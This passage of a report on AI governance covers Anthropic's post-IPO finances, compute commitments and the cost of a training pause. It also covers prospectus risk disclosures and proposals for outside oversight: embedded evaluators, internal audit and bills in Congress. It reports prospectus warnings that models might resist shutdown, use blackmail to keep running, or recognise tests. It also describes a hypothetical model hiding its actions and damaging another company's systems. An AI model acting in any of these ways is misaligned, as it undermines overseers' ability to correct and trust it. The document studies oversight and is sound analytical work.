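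Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* reported that at the end of June, before its listing, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding. These holdings totaled $131.7 billion and had barely changed by the end of September. The proceeds of the listing bring the total to roughly $237 billion, before subtracting anything the company has spent since.

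Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. It spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure over the same period and had an operating loss of $1.3 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, with an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss that quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of it came from an accounting rule about *convertible notes*, debt that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, so does the value of the notes, and the company must record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash.

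### Computing contracts

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion on computing, nearly seven times what it held in September. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, $69.8 billion of this falls in the 12 months from September 30 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Earlier reports gave totals of $518 billion and $807 billion, but they counted different sets of contracts.

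Most amounts in the table come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. The terms and Microsoft's amount come mainly from a September draft of the prospectus, described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The SpaceX terms come from Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic can leave |
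| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | About $161 billion, for leased equipment | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | It must pay the difference if it uses less |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | About $110 billion | Terms similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |

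About 80 percent of the $518 billion in the September draft was either impossible to cancel or payable whether or not Anthropic used the chips. Anthropic had a business reason to accept such terms. It usually books computing power 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter, customers wanted more than it had, so it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices.

Computing contracts also affect safety decisions years later. If Anthropic's directors conclude in 2029 that the company should train fewer models, it will still owe the money it promised in 2026. The contracts will therefore help determine how much a pause costs, even if nobody discussed one when signing them.

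### What a three-month pause would cost

Suppose Anthropic stops all training from January through March 2027 and leaves the SpaceX chips idle. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month for them once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Three months would cost $9.3 billion, about 7 percent of what Anthropic held in mid-2026, or 4 percent if the money from the listing is included. Canceling wouldn't avoid this cost, because even if Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, the contracts would run until late April and late June.

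The example probably understates what the chips could earn. A company that couldn't meet its customers' demand in the third quarter could use some of the chips to run the models it already sells. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reported that each dollar Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter brought in more than two dollars of revenue. At that rate, using half of the SpaceX chips to serve paying customers would cover the $9.3 billion, if enough customers were waiting.

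Pausing training and withholding a finished model have different costs:

| Decision | What still earns money | What Anthropic loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause training for three months | All models on sale, about $17 billion a quarter at the third-quarter rate | Payments for idle chips now, and sales later because the next model is late |
| Withhold a finished model for three months | All older models | Sales of a model it has already paid to train |
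| Withdraw a model already on sale | Whatever customers accept in its place | Existing sales, and perhaps the customers |

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Delaying a model is therefore expensive, but it would put less than 80 percent of revenue at risk, because most customers who buy the new model would otherwise have used the old one. If a new model would have raised quarterly revenue by a fifth, from $17 billion to $20.4 billion, withholding it for a quarter would cost the company $3.4 billion, minus what it would have spent running the model.

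The calculation leaves out a lot. SpaceX charges different fees while it is still delivering capacity, and chips from Anthropic's other suppliers would also sit idle. Competitors might win customers who never return, and researchers who want to train models might leave. Investors and lenders might see the pause as a sign of worse trouble. The calculation also excludes the benefits of the pause. If three months of work prevented an incident that cost $20 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the pause would save at least as much as it cost.

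Anthropic could therefore afford a three-month pause, but a slowdown lasting years would be much harder. Its commitments between October 2027 and the end of 2030 come to about $378 billion, or $116 billion a year. At the end of October 2026, its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would be short by $35 billion a year before paying its staff. The money it now holds could cover that shortfall until the end of 2030, but other expenses would use up much of the rest, and it would still owe about $448 billion.

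Anthropic has acknowledged that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase its risk of default, because customers pay largely for what they use while many of its costs are fixed (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). In effect, the company needs to keep growing to meet its commitments to suppliers. Amodei's proposal to slow the whole industry would test whether it could meet them, because its bills wouldn't shrink to match, even though competitors would be slowing too.

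### Suppliers who are also investors and competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, rent it computing power, sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and build competing AI models. Anthropic told investors that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA.

In the November sale to technology companies, Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of shares, AMD bought $2.5 billion, and Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron each bought $1 billion. The chip manufacturer TSMC bought $500 million. Google's purchase partly fulfilled an earlier promise to invest. Anthropic has committed to pay Google about 12 times the amount of that purchase, so Google should receive far more over the life of the contract than it invested.

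It is hard to say what these companies would want if Anthropic considered a pause. As shareholders, they would lose money if Anthropic's value fell, but as competitors, they might gain customers. As suppliers, they would still get most of their money from Anthropic in the short run, since it has to pay whether or not it uses the chips. They would not necessarily push for speed, and no public evidence shows that any of them has pressed Anthropic over a safety decision.

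Google and Amazon would be in a stronger position in a long slowdown. If Anthropic could no longer meet its payments, it would have to ask them to change the terms, and they could ask for something in return, such as earlier access to a model or a larger share of sales. Anthropic's newer plan to lease data centers directly may reduce this dependence, though it also adds fixed payments.

Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can cancel its computing contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, even if Anthropic can still pay. SpaceX also owns xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts suggested that the contract would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae. Neither company had reported giving notice.

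These arrangements also make the companies financially dependent on one another. Yeni Şafak reported that the International Monetary Fund feared a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and suppliers would miss out on revenue they had counted on. A long pause across the industry could have similar effects, so companies outside the laboratories have a reason to oppose one.

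### The share price

A fall in Anthropic's share price makes its shares less useful for paying people, though the company keeps the money it has already raised. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic has 1.77 billion stock options outstanding and has set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new employee plan. Paying staff $10 billion in stock takes about 120 million shares at $83 each, or 167 million at $60, so a lower price leaves existing shareholders owning less of the company. Employees whose options let them buy only above the market price gain nothing by using them, and a competitor can hire these employees more cheaply.

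The share price also matters for raising money. If Anthropic sells another $50 billion of shares at a price one-third lower, it has to issue 50% more of them. It may not need to raise money soon, given how much it holds. But in October it warned that it might need more financing earlier than expected, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Directors have more reason to worry about the effect of a delay if the company expects to sell shares next spring than if it has just sold them. Safety decisions should therefore be easiest for Anthropic shortly after a large fundraising, when it has cash and no immediate need to impress buyers.

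### Lenders and credit ratings

Lenders use *credit ratings*, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings of BBB- and above are *investment grade*, and lower ratings are speculative, or "junk." Kroll, a smaller agency, rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one step below investment grade. Bond fund managers expect similar grades from the three main agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears*.

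Many pension funds and insurers aren't allowed to buy junk bonds. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* puts the US market for investment-grade corporate bonds at $8.6 trillion and the junk market at about $1.7 trillion. Anthropic can borrow from either market, but it can't easily fund commitments of this size from the junk market alone.

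Anthropic's credit rating makes little difference to the cost of its $15 billion bank credit line. The interest rate is half a percentage point higher at BBB- than at A, which adds $75 million a year if Anthropic borrows the full amount. The effect is larger when other companies borrow to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. In one $35 billion deal of this kind, Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt, which carried interest of 5.75 percent. Lenders who took on Anthropic's credit risk wanted 8.5 percent, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. On $100 billion of debt, that gap would cost $2.75 billion a year, though it exists partly because those lenders are also repaid last.

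Broadcom has since agreed to support a second deal, for $63 billion. Anthropic can also borrow $77 billion through convertible notes from Broadcom, Google and Amazon. These suppliers are therefore lenders or guarantors too, and Anthropic may depend on them more if its credit rating stays low.

It is not clear whether lenders make a company less careful. They dislike a delay that reduces revenue while the payments stay the same. But like the ordinary suppliers in the *Amoral Drift* chapter, a lender has less reason than a shareholder to favor a gamble. A lender that understood AI safety might even insist on more testing, though there is little sign of that so far. One bond manager told The Business Times that the rating would depend on Anthropic's payment schedule, its short history and its circular dealings with suppliers. He didn't mention safety.

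Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying rating agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings once the companies listed, according to a Financial Times report cited in GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. If the banks succeed, the companies will be able to borrow more cheaply, which will make it easier to afford a delay but also easier to afford the next round of computing contracts.

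### What Anthropic told investors about safety

A company selling shares to the public in the United States must describe the important risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the prospectus is materially false or misleading, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risk factors, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

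The disclosures in the table appear in that report and in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Yeni Şafak and NDTV Profit.

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors |
| --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Loss of control | Models might resist shutdown or engage in blackmail to keep running |
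| Testing | Models may recognize a test, which limits what it can show about their safety |
| Releases | Staff make judgment calls about safety and may miss abilities they should restrict |
| Pace | AI that helps build AI could progress faster than Anthropic can evaluate and safeguard it |
| Insurance | The whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident |
| Returns | Safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress compared with less careful competitors |

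The disclosure about testing is the most important for anyone who has to approve a release. Halden's reviewers assumed that a model that behaved well in tests would behave well with customers. Anthropic has told investors that this assumption may fail and that a model may develop abilities nobody notices until after it goes on sale. A director who relies on a clean test result can't later claim that nobody warned the board about the limits of testing.

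These statements have some value because a false one can be expensive. The State of AI, an industry newsletter, pointed out before the filing that if Anthropic played down the danger, its alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, would be on record contradicting it. According to The Standard, the amended filings disclosed that Anthropic had met its AI research threshold and was considering requiring people to review decisions in some research and development processes.

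The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus protect the company as well as informing investors, and disclosing a risk doesn't oblige Anthropic to reduce it. A warning that models "could" cause a catastrophe is true whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. Anthropic called its safety work resource-intensive but didn't say how much it spends. thezvi thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

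Lawsuits have a similar limit. Under section 11, a buyer can recover at most the fall from the offer price. At the November 24 close of $81.90, that was $1.10 a share, or about $1.1 billion for all 980 million shares sold. The money would go to investors, not to members of the public harmed by a model. The State of AI argues that securities law assumes the worst outcome is a financial loss, and is therefore a poor fit for a product whose maker thinks it could kill everyone.

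Now that Anthropic is listed, investors can also sue over later statements that mislead them, though they usually have to show intent or recklessness. US law doesn't generally require a listed company to disclose every safety problem immediately. If Halden were listed and told investors that its tests had found nothing serious, the researcher's memo about the missing logs would be evidence against it. To avoid that, its lawyers might make sure the statement was accurate, or ask researchers to put less in writing.

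### Whether markets punish or reward caution

Amodei has argued that safety and sales go together. He told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expected failures of AI agents to cost investors money through lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower launches and lost trust.

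This argument is convincing for failures that customers experience themselves, such as an agent deleting a company's files, because the customer can buy from somebody else. It is much less convincing for a rare disaster that mostly harms outsiders, because shareholders' losses are limited. The price cannot reflect the most extreme case at all, since, as thezvi observed, Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

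Insurers could charge a careful laboratory lower premiums, as they do for buildings with sprinklers, but they would first have to offer insurance against an AI catastrophe. Anthropic says the industry may lack the capacity and expertise to do that. If so, a laboratory that halved the risk of catastrophe would save nothing on premiums.

Anthropic's share sale is some evidence against the view that investors punish caution because they pay for growth. The shares sold above the $70 to $78 range the company first proposed, after it had published 93 pages of risks and warned that its purpose might reduce returns. Buyers may have accepted the possibility of costly delays, or just not believed in it. Anthropic's warning about falling behind less careful competitors and the sales figures for new models support the view that investors punish caution.

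Price moves since then don't settle the matter:

| Date in 2026 | Safety news | Share price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 19 | None in particular | Closed at $97.17, up 17 percent on the offer price, while the wider market fell |
| November 20 | None in particular | Fell 8.5 percent to about $88.91 |
| November 24 | Axios reported employees' fears about unreleased models | Fell 6.5 percent to $81.90 |
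| November 30 | Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks | Up about 8 percent in early trading |

These price moves are weak evidence that investors fear danger and welcome caution. The shares fell more on November 20, when there was no comparable safety news, than on the day of the Axios report, and investors were also worried about Anthropic's debts that week. Fortune reported that by December 4 the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price. A stock that moves this much in two weeks would often rise or fall by 8 percent in a day, whether or not investors cared about that day's announcement.

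A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies after dozens of delays, releases and incidents. It would also need to account for what investors already expected. If they had feared a six-month delay, news of a six-week one could raise the share price even though they disliked delays. The November evidence rules out only the simplest claim, that any delay makes investors sell.

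### OpenAI's delayed listing

In June, Axios wrote that OpenAI would probably publish its prospectus before Anthropic priced its shares, but OpenAI now plans to wait until 2027. Altman called going public this year "ill-advised," and the company wants to see how the market receives other listings first, according to Yeni Şafak. Neither reason concerns safety, although OpenAI was dealing with its training pauses and the attack on Hugging Face at the time.

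While OpenAI stays private, it has no daily share price, so its executives could announce another training pause without seeing the company's value change within minutes. They still face pressure from investors, whose terms helped force the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI may also find it harder than Anthropic to pay for a pause. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported that OpenAI's losses deepened in the second quarter while Anthropic made a small operating profit.

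The wait also means outsiders know less about OpenAI than about Anthropic. They can look up when Anthropic's computing payments are due and what it has told investors about the limits of its tests. OpenAI filed its draft prospectus confidentially, and US rules let it keep the draft private until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

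## Proposals for a tested power to stop a model

Anthropic has told investors that its tests may miss dangerous abilities, but an investor who worries about this can do little except sell. Some people inside the companies have more formal power. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, though OpenAI has never said whether the committee has done so. Several proposals would give someone outside management the power to stop a model, or would make sure that whoever already has that power hears about a danger in time to use it.

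### "Who Can Say No?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while this can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to do so. Being able to warn, audit or recommend is not enough. At Halden, the researcher could detect the problem, the reviewers could challenge the launch and the chief executive could stop it, but nobody could do all three.

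They want every company that builds or uses frontier models to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
2. Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has neither used nor tested a stop can say so. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious activity by its agents would pass only part of this test, because it has a number but no named person.

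The first of three measures would give every consequential decision a named owner through a written record, started before anyone acts on the decision. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still undo it, and what happened afterward. The public would see a summary that names the decision-maker but not the challengers, whose names would stay with an independent supervisor. If Halden's chief executive launched over the researcher's objection, the summary would name only him. Earlier choices would need records too, so somebody would have to sign for the decision to test so few long jobs.

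People who expect blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. A surgeon, for example, can lower his death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers judge whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than judge the outcome. They admit that this would only reduce the problem. Some extra defensiveness would probably have helped at Halden, where nearly every other pressure was to launch on time.

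The second measure is an independent team inside each laboratory, with the same access as employees. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for it, so no company would pay its own supervisors. The team could stop the laboratory from starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. It would first take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent outside body, with a deadline at each step. The person with the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive.

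That outside body doesn't exist yet. The draft terms would bar any contributor from supplying more than 20 percent of the body's budget, so it would need at least five contributors.

A laboratory that accepted such a supervisor alone could fall behind rivals that didn't. Under the proposal, the stops would therefore take effect only once an agreed number of laboratories had signed, just as some treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. Until then, companies would only publish who holds each power, which wouldn't slow any of them down. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem of going first, but one reluctant company could keep every supervisor powerless if the others needed its signature. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere, so they expect to need a law in the end.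 They cite a precedent for starting with a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house examined its member banks by agreement and could expel them.

Having the power is also not enough if nobody uses it. Switzerland's financial supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

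Under the third measure, the company would publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents it had fixed in advance. The company would also state which checks it must finish before taking its next major step.

Suppose Halden finishes a model every 90 days, and one team reviews the models one at a time, taking 120 days for each. The review of the first model ends 120 days after the model is ready, and the review of the fourth ends 210 days after. By then Halden has built two more. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved questions that pile up in this way "review debt." These times don't measure safety, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it is. But a growing delay would be a warning to directors that they were approving models based on reviews of older ones.

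There is little direct evidence that these proposals would work at an AI company. The paper lists 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, but presents them as illustrations, not proof. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

### Internal audit and the three lines of defense

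A more conventional proposal comes from Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), he adapted a model that is common in banking and other industries. It assigns responsibility for risk to three groups, which would look roughly like this at Halden:

| Line | Who | Job | Reports to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Researchers and engineers who build and test the model | Manage the risks of their own work | Executives |
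| Second | Risk and compliance staff, and the safety reviewers | Set rules, advise the first line and challenge it | Executives |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check whether the first two lines work | The board, usually through its audit committee |

Internal auditors are company employees, but they are independent of senior management. Usually, the audit committee approves their plan and budget and decides whether to appoint or dismiss their head. If the auditors disagree with the chief executive, they can't stop a launch themselves, but they can tell the directors, who have the power to stop it.

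In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued that auditors could find risk controls that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. At Halden, an auditor could compare the researcher's memo with the one page that reached the chief executive and report that the finding about long jobs was missing. The board would then be more likely to know the facts itself, and so, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, would gain real authority without any new formal power.

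Audits usually take weeks, though, so one that began with the memo would probably not finish before a launch nine days away. Auditors are better suited to finding patterns, such as a company's summaries regularly leaving out what its testers consider most important.

Auditors can also end up checking only paperwork, confirming that a review took place, that three people attended and that somebody signed the form, without asking whether the tests were any good. Microsoft's internal audit already covers its safety framework, which still scored poorly for identifying risks. Schuett accepts that internal audit may not be enough, but considers it an obvious first step. Auditors could go beyond paperwork by running drills, such as planting a realistic but fake test result at Halden and timing how long it took to reach a director. If it never arrived, they would know that reporting had failed, even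 if the paperwork was correct.

### Embedded evaluators

Internal auditors still depend on the board's willingness to act, and the public rarely sees their reports. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

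Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. One of the sources said Anthropic had softened its position by October 8.

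By December the two companies had named these evaluators:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
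| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Models' capabilities and whether they behave as intended | Early stage, with more limited access than METR |
| METR, at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models; OpenAI chooses the staff it may interview |
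| Transluce, at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |

METR has the best terms of any outside evaluator, under an arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced it on October 15. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted text.

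OpenAI announced its four agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors may see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and in many cases it approves each member of the assessors' teams.

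If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that no common standard for embedded evaluation exists yet.

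The restriction on conversations is a serious weakness. Halden's researcher knew about the long jobs because she had read the transcripts, and an assessor would probably learn of them fastest by talking to her. OpenAI's employees have reason to hesitate to talk after the company dismissed three people in October. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his account.

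Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He still concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise, though they may satisfy the White House accord, in which six companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

None of the published terms lets an evaluator block a training run or a release. Evaluators who disagree with management can argue, publish, and complain about redactions. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a bank supervisor also has independent funding, known steps for moving from a question to an order, and the power to act. Publication can still put pressure on a listed company like Anthropic, which might have to explain a critical report to its shareholders, but it is less useful when a dangerous model goes on sale before the report comes out.

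#### Capture and scale

Evaluators who need a company's money or goodwill may be reluctant to criticize it. Anthropic writes that an evaluator should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. Faculty's independence is doubtful. Anthropic will pay for its work directly, and Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with a laboratory they assess.

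Anthropic is discussing arrangements in which nonprofits would use their own funding. METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its AI research threshold, which suggests that an evaluator can work closely with a company and still speak out. But companies also choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that gives up its access loses the information that makes its reports worth reading. A common fund would fix the payments but not this dependence. Ending the dependence would require someone other than the company to choose the evaluators and decide when they leave.

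The small number of evaluators is a separate difficulty. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He would rather have six than none, but called the arrangement a pilot. Anthropic has about 30,000 internal AI agents, so each of the six METR evaluators would have about 5,000 to watch.

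Evaluators can use their own AI agents for some of the reading, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did after getting six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones reported that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, found the agents' output often incomplete, wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. For now, using more people would be safer.

### What the bills in Congress would change

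In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei proposed his plan while his company was winning the race. Anthropic partly agrees that the industry shouldn't police itself. In June 2026 it called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November, Amodei included compulsory embedded evaluators among five principles for a law.

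Three proposals in Congress would go further than the voluntary arrangements. Transformer's *The Strongest AI Bills Yet* (2026) describes them as they stood on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

| Proposal | What would change inside a company | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
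| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Executives could no longer have the last word on a dangerous model, but would face no binding federal safety standards | Revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Executives would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators would work inside the company, which would be liable for its models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

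The MONITOR Act would change a decision like Halden's the most. Halden's model goes on sale unless somebody senior objects, whereas under the bill it would stay off the market until the regulator agreed. The company would then have a reason to produce good evidence, because weak evidence would delay approval. Under the SAFE AI draft, evaluators inside the companies would work for a public employer, so the companies could not dismiss them or stop paying them. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

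A required approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" in which researchers test a model. A regulator could therefore approve a dangerous model or delay a harmless one. But executives who approve their own releases rely on the same weak tests and also gain from the sale. The tests' limits are a reason for the regulator to proceed carefully, but not a reason to leave the decision with the company.

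American developers would also object that foreign competitors need no approval from Washington. A law would at least slow the American companies together, which no company can do alone, but it would not resolve the competition with China. The objection would be much harder to answer if the regulator took six months to review each model than if it took three weeks.

The liability in the SAFE AI draft could lead companies to discourage researchers from putting safety problems in writing. If Halden's model hid its actions from a customer and damaged another company's systems, the researcher's memo would help the victim's lawyers prove that Halden had known of the danger. Halden's own lawyers might therefore ask testers to report such problems by phone. The strength of this incentive depends on the rule Congress writes. The memo could decide the case if the victim had to prove carelessness.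 If Halden had to pay regardless of what its managers had known, the memo would add much less to its liability, and executives would have a financial reason to read it before the launch.

A duty to keep decision records, like the one in *Who Can Say No?*, would also make it riskier to leave out testers' objections, because their absence would look suspicious in court. Whistleblower protection would help too, since a researcher told to stop writing things down could report the instruction.

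These proposals are unlikely to take effect soon. Like the whistleblower bill, any of them still pending in early January 2027 will lapse when this Congress ends. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would begin 18 months after it became law, so even if it were signed in January, they would not take effect until the middle of 2028. In the meantime, Amodei wants companies to set common standards voluntarily and have embedded evaluators check that the companies follow them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.
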